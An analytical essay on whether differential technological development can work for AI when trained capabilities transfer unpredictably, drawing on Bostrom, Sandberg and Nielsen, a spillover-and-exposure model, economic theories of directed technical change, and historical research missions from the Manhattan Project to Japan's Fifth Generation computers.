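# Is differential technological development feasible when AI capabilities transfer unpredictably?

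## What is differential technological development, and what does it require?

Differential technological development is a policy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing those that increase it, so that the protective ones arrive first. Its supporters address it mainly to governments, research funders and companies. They care about the order because a vaccine that reaches clinics before anyone can build the virus protects people it could not protect if it arrived two years later.

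The idea was first developed for biotechnology and nanotechnology. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a harder case, because abilities that developers train for one purpose carry over to others. In December 2026 US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. A day later, Deccan Chronicle's *AI Math Breakthroughs Raise Fears Of Cracking Encryption* (2026) linked the worry about encryption to AI's success in advanced mathematics. A funder who supported AI mathematics in the hope of new theorems may also have funded progress in code-breaking.

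### Bostrom's argument

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined differential technological development as an attempt to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up that of beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He thought it was probably impossible to stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and some technologies need no rare material or large factory that an inspector could watch. A leaky ban is sometimes good enough, as with ozone-destroying chemicals, where a few offenders do limited damage. But if the ban is on a machine that copies itself in the natural environment, a single breach could be fatal. Bostrom argued that people can still influence how fast technologies develop and, to some extent,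 in what order.

For biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. For nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers acquired the means of attack.

A later chapter by Anders Sandberg, *Differential Technology Development*, extends the argument to a longer timescale using Bostrom's technology completion conjecture. The conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology offers. If that is even roughly true, most of what people can still choose is the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines, which could have come before long-range sea voyages. If they had, the New World would have escaped its great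 epidemics.

The premise about bans is probably too strong. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) compares bans to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He thinks it plausible that public opposition stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology, despite their commercial potential, by making development so expensive that few people attempted it. If so, commercial potential depends partly on politics, and slowing is a more useful tool than Bostrom allowed. This criticism doesn't undermine differential technological development itself, since delaying harmful technologies is half of the policy.

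Two details of Bostrom's account matter more for AI than they did for his own examples. In 2002 he wrote of slowing the *implementation* of dangerous technologies, but by 2019, in a definition that Nielsen quotes, he wrote of slowing their *development*. A government can allow research and restrict only the use of its results, but that is weak protection when anyone can copy the results. Bostrom also counted developments that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, or as an advantage if countries "we identify as responsible" make them. A general advance in AI could easily be neutral in this sense, and the policy gives little guidance for such cases.

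### Four kinds of technology and two conditions

*Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, gives the fullest academic account. The group was mostly based at Oxford and included Sandberg. Their model is climate policy, where governments advanced low-emission energy to reduce the harm from an older technology. They look across a portfolio of technologies for cases where one lowers the risk from another. In an online summary of the paper, they sort technologies into four categories. The examples below come from Sandberg's chapter.

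| Category | Relation to the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing technology | Causes gradual, hidden harm or could cause a catastrophe | Research that makes a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible |
| Safety technology | Reduces the harm by modifying the risky technology | Carbon capture at a fossil-fuel power plant |
| Defensive technology | Reduces the harm and leaves the risky technology as it was | Seat belts |
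| Substitute technology | Gives similar benefits at lower risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels |

The line between safety and defence is blurry. Sandberg classes seat belts as defence because they leave the basic technology of the car unchanged, though a carmaker could reasonably call them a modification. The distinction matters little, and the word "safeguard" can cover both. A substitute is different because it removes the reason for using the risky technology at all.

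Differential technological development also requires people to adopt safeguards and use them properly once they are invented. Sandberg mentions permissive action links, locks that the United States began adding to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent misuse. Military resentment delayed their introduction for many years, and the officers in charge may have set the codes to all zeros.

Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach is useful in practice only if someone can anticipate or identify a technology's impacts and someone can change the relative timing of technologies. They find that "both are sometimes viable". That finding stayed the same across versions of the paper, while the proposal became more modest. The 2022 working paper offered a principle for responsible innovation. The revised abstract describes one lens for generating options, which policymakers should then weigh more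 broadly, and the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), changed the name.

"Sometimes viable" means only that each condition holds in some cases. It leaves open how common those cases are and whether both conditions hold *at the same time* for the same technology, which is what a funder needs. There is a well-known reason to doubt that they will. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life, its harms are too poorly understood to support effective control. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote in 1980, in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*; once the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

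The Collingridge dilemma has exceptions. Sandberg's clearest example of differential technological development is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Cryptographers know in advance that a mature quantum computer would break nearly all current encryption, and they can build the replacement now. They have both foresight and control because the threat is specific and the machine that poses it is hard to build. In its original wording, *Differential technology development* (2022) adds that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. Clean energy supports this, since fossil fuels had spread across the world long before their substitutes became cheap. But the harm from fossil fuels builds up over decades, and there is little opportunity to act late when the first serious use of a technology could be a catastrophe.

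### Why AI strains both conditions

Most of the difficulty comes from how developers build the leading AI systems. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training process adjusts. In pretraining, the first main stage, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code, and each error leads to a slight change in the parameters. A chemistry textbook, a sonnet and a report on a software flaw all change the same parameters, and nobody selects the resulting abilities one at a time. This produces a general-purpose model, which people can apply to many unrelated tasks.

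Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works especially well on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing a program that must pass tests or solving a mathematics problem with a known solution, because a computer can easily score a huge number of attempts. Developers choose these tasks, so this stage looks more like directed research than pretraining does. But training on one kind of task can improve the model on another, which researchers call transfer, and developers don't decide how far it extends. A model may also make a capability jump, meaning that an ability improves well beyond what its past trend predicted.

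Many of these abilities are dual-use, meaning people can use them for benefit or for serious harm. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the owner trying to repair a program and the intruder trying to break into it. Dual-use and transfer cause separate problems. If abilities were dual-use but never transferred, a funder would at least know which ability they were funding.

According to Sandberg, a technology's risks are easier to anticipate when they follow from one of its defining features, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly or under control. Nuclear weapons met the first condition. Long before anyone built one, physicists could tell from the difference in energy between nuclear and chemical reactions that it would be far more destructive than a conventional weapon. A general-purpose model has no comparable feature, because it is meant to be used for many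 different things.

On small steps, Sandberg's own chapter describes scams and disinformation from large language models (models pretrained on text) as very foreseeable, because they follow from scaling up what earlier language software could do. But its summary says the policy is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, which are unpredictable and often mix good and bad effects in complicated ways. These judgements are compatible, because extrapolation works for an ability that models already have in a weak form and that someone is measuring, but gives no warning of an ability that nobody has thought to test for. As for spread, a trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, though a developer can control its spread for a while by keeping the file private and selling access to the model.

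Capability transfer also makes the timing condition harder to meet. Changing the order in which two technologies arrive requires speeding up or delaying one more than the other. Researchers can work on quantum-resistant encryption without bringing quantum computers any closer. But if one training run makes a model better at both repairing software and breaking into it, a funder who brings the first capability forward by six months may bring the second forward by six months too, leaving their order unchanged.

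Demand is another obstacle to slowing a technology. Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that bans tend to fail when the incentives to obtain the technology are strong, when many parties are involved, and when people can develop it in small, cheap premises that are hard to monitor. AI clearly meets the first two conditions but only partly meets the third, because training the largest models requires data centres that are expensive and hard to hide.

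This does not apply equally to all of AI. A model trained only on weather records gains no skill at hacking, and a funder can classify it about as easily as a vaccine. Some of the safety work that supporters most want to speed up also doesn't depend on predicting which abilities AI will gain next. Sandbrink and colleagues call their approach potentially "particularly promising" for AI, and Sandberg thinks the case is very clear for alignment, which means designing AI systems that are motivated to behave safely. He argues that disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe. People can want that method first without knowing what the AI will be good at. It still matters whether safety research speeds up AI in general, and Nielsen says he is one of many people who have argued that some alignment work plausibly did.

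### Is the category clear enough to use?

Nielsen's main objection is that "risk-reducing" may not pick out a definite set of technologies. People often shorten Bostrom's definition to a preference for defensive over offensive technology, but Nielsen reports that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are which, and each side finds its own answer obvious.

One of his cases is "Star Wars", the shield against long-range missiles that President Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. The two superpowers relied on mutually assured destruction, the expectation that whoever struck first would suffer devastating retaliation. Although the shield looks purely defensive, many analysts argued that it would give the United States less to fear from retaliation and so might make it readier to strike first. The shield might also have provoked the Soviet Union into an ill-judged move.

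Vaccines look safer, and Nielsen tends to think they reduce risk on balance. But a government could deny a vaccine to some group, or develop one alongside a biological weapon to protect its own side. He cites accounts, which he does not vouch for, of invaders who deliberately spread smallpox among native populations while relying on their own immunity.

Two people can agree on exactly what a vaccine does in the body and still classify it differently, because its effect on risk depends on who controls it and how their rivals respond. These cases are therefore not failures of prediction in the ordinary sense. The missile shield is the stronger case because it creates danger by working as intended, whereas dangerous uses of vaccines are possible but unusual.

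Nielsen's most awkward example comes from Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies "especially worth promoting", which includes superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human intelligence. Bostrom acknowledged its dangers but thought humanity would have to face them eventually. He also argued that a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defences. Nielsen replies that it would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, and wonders whether views changed because people were focused on the dangers of nanotechnology around 2002 and on those of AI two decades later. But he also finds it increasingly plausible that using superintelligence to develop safeguards will prove essential.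 Sandberg says the argument for an early superintelligence is still widely debated.

One could reply that a classification can be provisional. Doctors prescribe drugs without fully knowing their long-term effects, and revise their practice as evidence comes in. Nielsen similarly proposes that evaluators regularly re-examine whether a line of work reduces risk, and that the evaluations be independent and come from diverse sources. He suggests that prediction markets and more historical study might help. He also grants that it is often reasonably clear whether an existing technology reduces risk, as with flame-retardant building materials or aircraft safety engineering. The long-run effects of new technologies are harder to judge.

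This answers a good part of the objection. A funder needs only a judgement good enough for the next grant, not a permanent label for every technology, and Sandberg observes that people disagree less about what makes things safer than about whether a technology is good overall. But revising a judgement helps only if the mistake can still be corrected. A funder can end a grant, but nobody can withdraw a published method or a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and Bostrom stressed how hard it is to stop a technology spreading once many people share it. Funders also have to review their judgements faster than the technology changes, which is hard when a new ability can appear between one model and the next.

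Sandberg describes a problem that independent evaluators can create, the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most mistaken among them may decide for everyone. Suppose ten funders each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a safeguard, their errors are independent, and any one of them can pay for it. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Sandberg points out that the same effect helps good projects, which need only one sponsor to see their value. A diversity of evaluators is therefore a clear gain when they pool their judgements, but it makes both good and bad projects more likely to go ahead when each acts alone. More evaluators also won't settle disputes about values. Bostrom listed surveillance as a technology that reduces risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

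### Three separate questions

The category is therefore usable with care, but whether the policy is feasible depends on three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether anyone can choose a safeguard or substitute and make it arrive sooner. Defensive acceleration, a programme of the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin that *Beyond Defensive Technology* discusses alongside Bostrom's idea, mainly emphasises this. The second is whether anyone can slow harmful technologies without also holding back the useful work around them. The third is whether anyone can tell in advance which technologies will be beneficial and which will be harmful.

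A society might manage any one of these without the others. Government money could reliably speed up a technology even if forecasts of its uses were poor, and a forecaster could foresee a danger that no government could delay. The third also affects how useful the first is, because funders who are better at speeding things up do more damage when they pick the wrong thing.

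## How much spillover can the strategy tolerate?

A misjudged project does harm when it speeds up a danger more than the protection against it. How much harm depends on how much time the defenders had to spare. A small model with made-up numbers can illustrate which facts matter, but it can't measure how risky any real project is.

### Lead time and exposure

Suppose that a safeguard will be in working use *L* months before the dangerous use arrives. If the safeguard is late, *L* is negative. A project brings the safeguard forward by *b* months, and for each of those months it brings the dangerous use forward by *s* months. The number *s* is the spillover ratio. A project with *s* = 0 speeds up only the safeguard, one with *s* = 1 moves both dates equally, and one with *s* above 1 moves the danger more. After the project, the lead is:

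*L* + *b*(1 − *s*)

The exposure window is the time from when the dangerous use arrives until the safeguard is deployed and working. It equals the size of the lead when the lead is negative and is zero otherwise.

Suppose a project brings a safeguard forward by six months. The funder thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it has no spillover and a 20 per cent chance that the spillover ratio, *s*, is 4. The average ratio is 0.8, so the safeguard gains an average of 6 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.2 months on the danger. Whether the project also reduces exposure depends on when the safeguard and the danger would otherwise have arrived.

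| Safeguard at the start | Exposure without the project (months) | Exposure if *s* = 0 | Exposure if *s* = 4 | Expected exposure with the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months late | 12 | 6 | 30 | 10.8 |
| 4.5 months late | 4.5 | 0 | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 months ahead | 0 | 0 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 18 months ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the safeguard is 12 months late, it stays late in both outcomes, so each month gained or lost changes the exposure by one month, and only the average spillover matters. The good outcome has an 80% chance and removes six months of exposure, while the bad one has a 20% chance and adds 18. Weighted by those chances, the reduction is 4.8 months and the increase is 3.6, so exposure falls by 1.2 months on average.

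When the safeguard is already two months ahead, the good outcome has no benefit because there is no exposure to remove. The bad outcome brings the danger forward by 24 months and the safeguard by six, which uses up the two-month lead and leaves 16 months of exposure. The bad outcome has a one-in-five chance, so the project now adds an average of 3.2 months of exposure, making it harmful rather than helpful even though its average spillover is the same.

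A strategy of funding safeguards that are far behind can tolerate an average spillover ratio of up to 1. For a safeguard that is already ahead, funders should look at whether *s* could exceed 1 + *L*/*b*, rather than at its average, because exposure appears above that limit. The limit is one and a third in the example, and a larger project lowers it towards 1. With these odds, the project breaks even when the safeguard is 4.5 months late. Funders should therefore worry most about rare, large spillovers when the race is close or the defenders are slightly ahead. A lead of 18 months is enough to prevent exposure even in the bad outcome.

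### Rollout time

The lead has to last until safeguards are installed and working, because they protect no one before then. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes critical infrastructure whose software goes unpatched for years or even decades. Some systems cannot stop running for an update, some depend on a supplier that has gone out of business, and others have to remain compatible with old software.

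Suppose an electricity company plans to finish replacing its vulnerable equipment on the day it expects an attack to become possible. If the attack becomes possible 12 months early, the company is exposed for up to 12 months, however good the new equipment is. The exposure is shorter only if the company can speed up the remaining work or if the half-finished replacement gives some protection. The obvious remedy is to plan to finish early, but that means paying for protection before anyone can show that the threat is close.

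Rollout time also matters for general advances in research, which Bostrom treated as neutral for security if they help attack and defence equally. Imagine that researchers will finish a safeguard in 12 months, that installing it takes another 12, and that the danger arrives in 24, so there is no exposure. If AI doubles the speed of all research but not of installation, the safeguard is ready in month 6 and installed in month 18, but the danger arrives in month 12. Defenders face six months of exposure. The advance favours neither side's researchers, yet it brings the safeguard's installation forward by six months and the danger by 12, a spillover ratio of 2. This could easily happen. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI.

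*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) is more favourable to faster science. In its simple framework, large organisations have the newest capabilities and provide the defence, while the danger comes from small organisations, which lag behind. Faster science increases both groups' capabilities but widens the gap between them. With a five-year lag, large organisations are 61 per cent ahead if capabilities grow by 10 per cent a year and 149 per cent ahead if they grow by 20 per cent. Faster science still widens the gap if AI gives small organisations some of the newest capabilities, but not if it gives them all of them.

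The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A government may have far more capability than a criminal group and still need a year to patch its hospitals. The advantage of speed also depends on attackers staying a fixed number of years behind, which is doubtful when they can copy a trained model or rent access to one.

### Steering research between clean and dirty technologies

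Economists have a more developed theory of how to favour one technology over another, called directed technical change. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that makes its output from a clean input and a dirty one. Scientists choose to improve whichever kind of machine is more profitable to work on. Research tends to be more profitable where machines are already good, since each improvement builds on the last, and where the market is larger. Higher prices for the less advanced technology's output favour research on that technology instead. When buyers can substitute one input for the other, the more advanced technology attracts the research. Dirty machines start ahead, so without intervention they attract all the research until the environment collapses.

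A government can break this pattern by subsidising clean research. Once clean machines are far enough ahead, scientists will choose to work on them even without a subsidy. How long the subsidy must last depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between the inputs when relative prices change. If ε is at least 1/(1 − α), where α is roughly the share of income spent on machines, a temporary subsidy is enough to avoid disaster, provided the environment starts in good enough condition. With α set to one third, the threshold is 1.5.

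If the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs is between 1 and 1.5, clean research makes the economy richer and the extra demand keeps dirty production growing, so the government has to intervene permanently. Below 1, the inputs are complements, so the economy needs more of both to grow, and only ending growth prevents environmental disaster.

Even a temporary policy can last a long time. In the paper's worked example with ε = 10, clean inputs reach 90 per cent of production in 30 years. With ε = 3, that takes more than a century, even if all research switches to clean technology immediately. Delay is also harmful, because dirty machines keep improving. In one version with ε = 10, waiting ten years does as much harm as a permanent 8.5 per cent cut in consumption.

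These results come from a model, though the paper cites evidence that energy-saving research does respond to prices. *To Everything There Is a Season* (Hart 2019) reports very different results from a climate model of the same family, although its subsidies for clean research also start large and then decline.

The encouraging result for differential technological development applies mainly to substitutes. Acemoglu and colleagues also modeled a case in which researchers can make machines more productive or make the same machines less polluting. Subsidies for the less polluting machines can still prevent a disaster, but they have to be permanent and reduce long-run growth, because a cleaner version of a dirty machine doesn't replace it. Most safeguards against AI misuse are more like the cleaner machine than a substitute such as a wind turbine. A software patch lets people keep using the program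 and gives attackers no reason to stop looking for flaws. Funders of such safeguards should probably expect to keep paying for as long as the danger lasts.

### When the two technologies share knowledge

The 2012 model mostly assumes that better fossil-fuel technology doesn't lead directly to better renewable energy, though according to the paper, its qualitative results still hold with limited spillovers. *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (Donald, 2025) focuses on such spillovers. For example, Tesla's engineers built their first prototype by taking the engine out of a conventional car and filling the space with batteries, so they did not have to invent the rest of the car.

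In Donald's two-technology example, the leading technology locks out the other one only if:

Φ < η(1 − α)(σ − 1)

Φ is the total knowledge flowing in both directions, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. η reflects how slowly the returns to research diminish as more scientists join, and α is now the share of production that goes to inputs such as fuel. If a lot of knowledge flows between the technologies, the lagging one can catch up, and a modest policy can start a transition.

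The same flows limit how much a subsidy changes the gap between the technologies in the long run. This lasting effect is proportional to 1/(Φ − η(1 − α)(σ − 1)). If η(1 − α)(σ − 1) is 0.2, raising Φ from 0.3 to 0.7 cuts the multiplier from 10 to 2. In Donald's account, policy can bring about fast change or a large lasting lead, but not both.

This is fairly good news for clean energy, where the helpful technology has to catch up, but not for a safeguard that must stay ahead of an attack, because there the attacker is catching up. Donald's "fast" adjustment is also slow by AI standards. In his simulation of a carbon price and clean-research subsidy in the United States, half the adjustment takes 83 years in transport and 97 in electricity. A funder hoping to gain six months on an attacker can use this theory to predict the direction of the effect, but not its timing.

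### Adopting a technology slowly while learning its harms

A government might slow the use of research results until people know more, instead of steering the research itself. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model the choice of when to switch each sector of an economy from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's quality.

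Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one is. In one example, the initial chance is 20 per cent, and if a disaster is coming, the average wait for it is 20 years. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40.

The best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt first and the others follow, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the damage would be large, a faster-improving technology should eventually spread *more slowly*. Faster improvement makes an irreversible mistake worse, and it makes future output so valuable that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In the paper's example, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8 per cent. Without regulation,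 companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The paper suggests a regulatory sandbox as one remedy, in which sectors with low potential damage may use the technology freely while the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model gives some theoretical support for slowing risky uses of a technology without stopping it. They note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else prevents misuse, which a good safeguard could do. But their case for waiting depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology.

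Joshua Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, assumes instead that people learn about harm only through use. If the chance of harm again starts at 20 per cent and half the economy uses the technology for one period without trouble, the chance falls to about 11 per cent. If nobody uses it, waiting leaves the chance at 20 per cent. Gans finds that a regulator may even want to direct more research to the leading technology, so that its benefits outweigh its harms if the harms prove real. He also finds that making companies liable for damage often works better than restricting a technology in advance.

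Each account of learning is plausible for some harms. Researchers can test for certain dangerous abilities in a laboratory, whereas the effects of chatbots on schooling may become clear only after many schools have used them. But Gans's case for pressing ahead holds only when the harm is limited. In his main model, the harm is at most twice the benefit of one step in quality, so two successful steps offset it. Better quality cannot make up for a catastrophe that kills a large part of the population, and a company cannot pay for the damage afterwards.

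### When both uses draw on one model

These theories rely on distinctions that a general-purpose model blurs. In the climate economy, a scientist works on either clean or dirty machines. In an AI model, subsidizing defensive training may also improve offensive capabilities through transfer, by an amount that nobody chose. Defense and offense are therefore much more closely connected than the two stocks of knowledge in Donald's theory, which have only some borrowing between them.

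A temporary clean-energy subsidy can succeed because clean power does the same job as dirty power, so people eventually switch and the government can withdraw its support. Attackers won't switch to defensive technology just because it gets cheaper, so a funder can't rely on the market to replace a subsidy unless it has found a true substitute for the risky technology.

Slow adoption has a related difficulty. A government can in principle allow a technology in offices and forbid it in power stations, but someone with office access to a general-purpose model may use it to attack a power station. Acemoglu and Lensman also treat the possibility of disaster as a fixed fact about one technology, so in their analysis years without a disaster are reassuring. If each new model may have an ability that the last one lacked, ten months without a disaster under an old model are much weaker evidence that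 its successor is safe.

Some distinctions remain. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) points out that it is hard for one state to tell whether another's computing resources are offensive or defensive, but considers civilian and military capabilities easier to tell apart. People may therefore be able to separate uses after training that they cannot separate during it. A developer who gives defenders access three months before anyone else can extend the defenders' lead by up to three months without training a purely defensive model. The defenders still have to find the flaws and install the fixes in that time.

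### What the exposure model leaves out

The exposure model leaves out the project's direct benefits. Software that repairs flaws saves money and prevents ordinary crime. Those benefits might justify 3.2 months of expected exposure to a minor threat, but they would hardly justify the same exposure to an engineered pandemic.

Counting months of exposure also treats every month as equally harmful. If attackers improve with practice, so that harm grows with the square of the exposure window, the late safeguard project also becomes a mistake. The harm without it is 12² = 144 units, and the expected harm with it is 0.8 × 6² + 0.2 × 30² = 208.8. If all the harm comes on the first day, shortening the window from 12 months to six prevents none of it. The claim that only the average spillover matters for a late safeguard holds when harm accumulates at a steady rate.

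A competing developer might respond to one laboratory's progress by speeding up its own work, which would raise the effective spillover ratio even if no knowledge leaked. Attackers might also exploit a different weakness once the safeguard is in place.

A funder would still need an estimate of *s* before paying for the project. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Li Gan (2026) tried to estimate the value of such knowledge. In his model, a regulator decides how an AI laboratory divides its computing power between improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. The regulator must choose before knowing how safety research works, and Gan tests 13 possibilities. In three of them, safety work also speeds up capability research, and each unit of computing power spent on safety contributes as much to capabilities as a fifth of a unit spent on them directly.

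With a small budget and one set of assumptions about customers, the regulator's choice can make the probability of catastrophe up to 5.90 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. The regulator could avoid this loss entirely by knowing in advance whether spillover is present, but knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

This supports investigating spillover as well as how effective a safeguard will be when funders make decisions. But Gan's result has a different cause from the exposure model's. In Gan's model, spillover reduces the delay and lost services that safety work causes, and the uninformed regulator chooses too little of that work. With the regulator's plan held fixed, spillover raises the probability of catastrophe only from 58.05 to 58.68 per cent. Gan also gives spillover a single modest size, so his calculation omits the rare, large spillover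 that damages a narrow lead. He also doesn't model how rivals respond.

Chan and colleagues report that there is little data on the consequences of automating AI research, including whether safety teams gain more from it than other teams. They urge companies to track the difference, starting with staff surveys and tests of how well AI performs each kind of research. They also suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure. The surveys and tests could narrow estimates of the average spillover, which a funder needs to know for a safeguard that is far behind.

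Records of past projects would be less useful for a safeguard with a narrow lead, because rare spillovers seldom show up in a short record. If each project has an independent 20 per cent chance of a large spillover, a funder who supports five projects has about a one-in-three chance of seeing none (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

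## Can funders speed up the technology they choose?

One assumption in the exposure model was that a project can bring a safeguard forward by some number of months. Governments have often tried to speed up chosen technologies, usually through mission-oriented programmes, meaning publicly funded research organised around a stated practical goal. Some of these programmes met their deadlines, and others never reached their goals.

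The funding programs that worked mostly had a scientific basis that experts already understood, a goal that anyone could check, and a buyer for the result. The scientific basis matters because funders can pay engineers to build something but can't make a missing discovery arrive by a set date. With a checkable goal, managers can see when to drop an approach that isn't working, and a buyer gives people a reason to keep producing the technology after the prototype.

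| Programme | Goal | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | An atomic bomb before Germany had one | $22 billion (2008 dollars) | First test in July 1945 |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | A person on the Moon by the end of the 1960s | $98 billion (2008 dollars) | First landing in July 1969 |
| US energy research after the 1970s oil shocks | Cheaper and more secure energy | $118 billion over 35 years (2008 dollars) | Mixed |
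| War on Cancer, from 1971 | A cure for cancer | $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years | No general cure |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Computers that reason and converse | $400 million | Working prototypes with few users |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Military machines that see, understand speech and plan | $1 billion | Faster computers and partial demonstrations |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–21 | 300 million vaccine doses, the first by January 2021 | $18 billion | Two vaccines in use in December 2020 |

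The first three costs come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

### The bomb, the Moon and cancer

When President Roosevelt gave final approval for the atomic bomb in December 1942, physicists had known about nuclear fission for four years, and a team in Chicago had just produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. The main uncertainty was how to make enough bomb material. The project built uranium plants at Oak Ridge and plutonium plants at Hanford because nobody knew which route would produce bomb material effectively (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Engineers at Oak Ridge ran three processes for enriching uranium. In July 1944 the bomb designers abandoned their first plutonium design, which would have gone off too early, and switched to one that crushed the plutonium with explosives. They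 tested it successfully a year later. A funder who had backed a single route in 1942 could easily have chosen the wrong one.

Apollo also began with a fixed goal but no settled method. President Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961, but NASA didn't decide until July 1962 to use a small lander that would separate from a mother ship in lunar orbit. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* reports that spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and totaled $309 billion in 2025 dollars. That total is well above the Congressional Research Service's figure even after adjusting for ordinary inflation, so estimates of what the speed cost vary a good deal. The government was the only customer, and nobody has walked on the Moon since it stopped paying for landings in 1972.

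The energy programmes cost more than Apollo, but the Congressional Research Service reports that people generally view them as less successful. New energy technologies had to compete with the oil, coal and gas that households and power companies could already buy, and falling oil prices in the 1980s made this harder. "Cheaper energy" also has no obvious point at which the goal is met. The comparison is a little unfair, since the $118 billion spent on energy covered many technologies over a much longer period.

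President Nixon compared the War on Cancer to splitting the atom and reaching the Moon. Campaigners had asked for a cure by the US bicentennial in 1976, and the National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled between 1971 and 1977. But nobody yet understood what makes a cell cancerous. The biologist Sol Spiegelman warned that an all-out effort would be like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues did not show until 1976 that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus came from a gene in normal cells. Cancer is also many diseases, so there was no single test of success.

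The age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. Much of the fall came from people smoking less, and the rest from earlier detection and better treatment. Imatinib, a drug that blocks the faulty protein behind one kind of leukaemia, reached patients in 2001, and drugs that lift natural limits on the immune response followed a decade later. The money paid for many of the laboratories and trials that later advances relied on, but it didn't produce a cure on anything like the promised schedule.

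### Operation Warp Speed and the research before it

Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, comes closest to what supporters of differential technological development want, because it tried to speed up a safeguard. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop. Companies normally finish one stage of testing before paying for the next, and build up manufacturing last. Under Warp Speed, they ran large trials and manufactured doses at the same time, and the government took on much of the financial risk of a vaccine failing.

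Officials backed six vaccine candidates, two for each of three methods. One method used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's cells to make a viral protein. Another used a harmless virus to deliver the instructions, and the third injected the protein itself. Both mRNA vaccines won emergency authorisation in December 2020. One of the harmless-virus vaccines followed in February 2021 and one of the protein vaccines in July 2022. The other two candidates never reached the US market. In May 2020 no company had ever sold an mRNA vaccine, so an official who had to pick one method then might reasonably have picked a different one.

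Much of the speed came from earlier research. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of RNA's chemical building blocks stops the RNA from setting off a harmful immune reaction. In 2017 researchers studying MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, published a way to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. Moderna's vaccine used both discoveries. The first volunteer received it in March 2020, two months before the government announced Warp Speed.

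It is harder to say how many months Warp Speed saved. Pfizer accepted an advance order worth $1.95 billion but no Warp Speed money for development, and its vaccine won authorisation a week before Moderna's, whose development the government had funded. This is only weak evidence that the subsidy made little difference, because Pfizer was rich enough to take the risk alone and Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, probably wasn't. Delivery then became the bottleneck. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 but reached about 3 million.

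### Two missions in AI

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge, translate between languages and hold a conversation. The researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They also designed special hardware to run such programs on many processors at once.

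The project built the hardware, with its own operating system and programming language. But ordinary computers were improving so quickly that few customers wanted a specialised machine, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software to anyone for free. The project never came close to its goals in translation and conversation.

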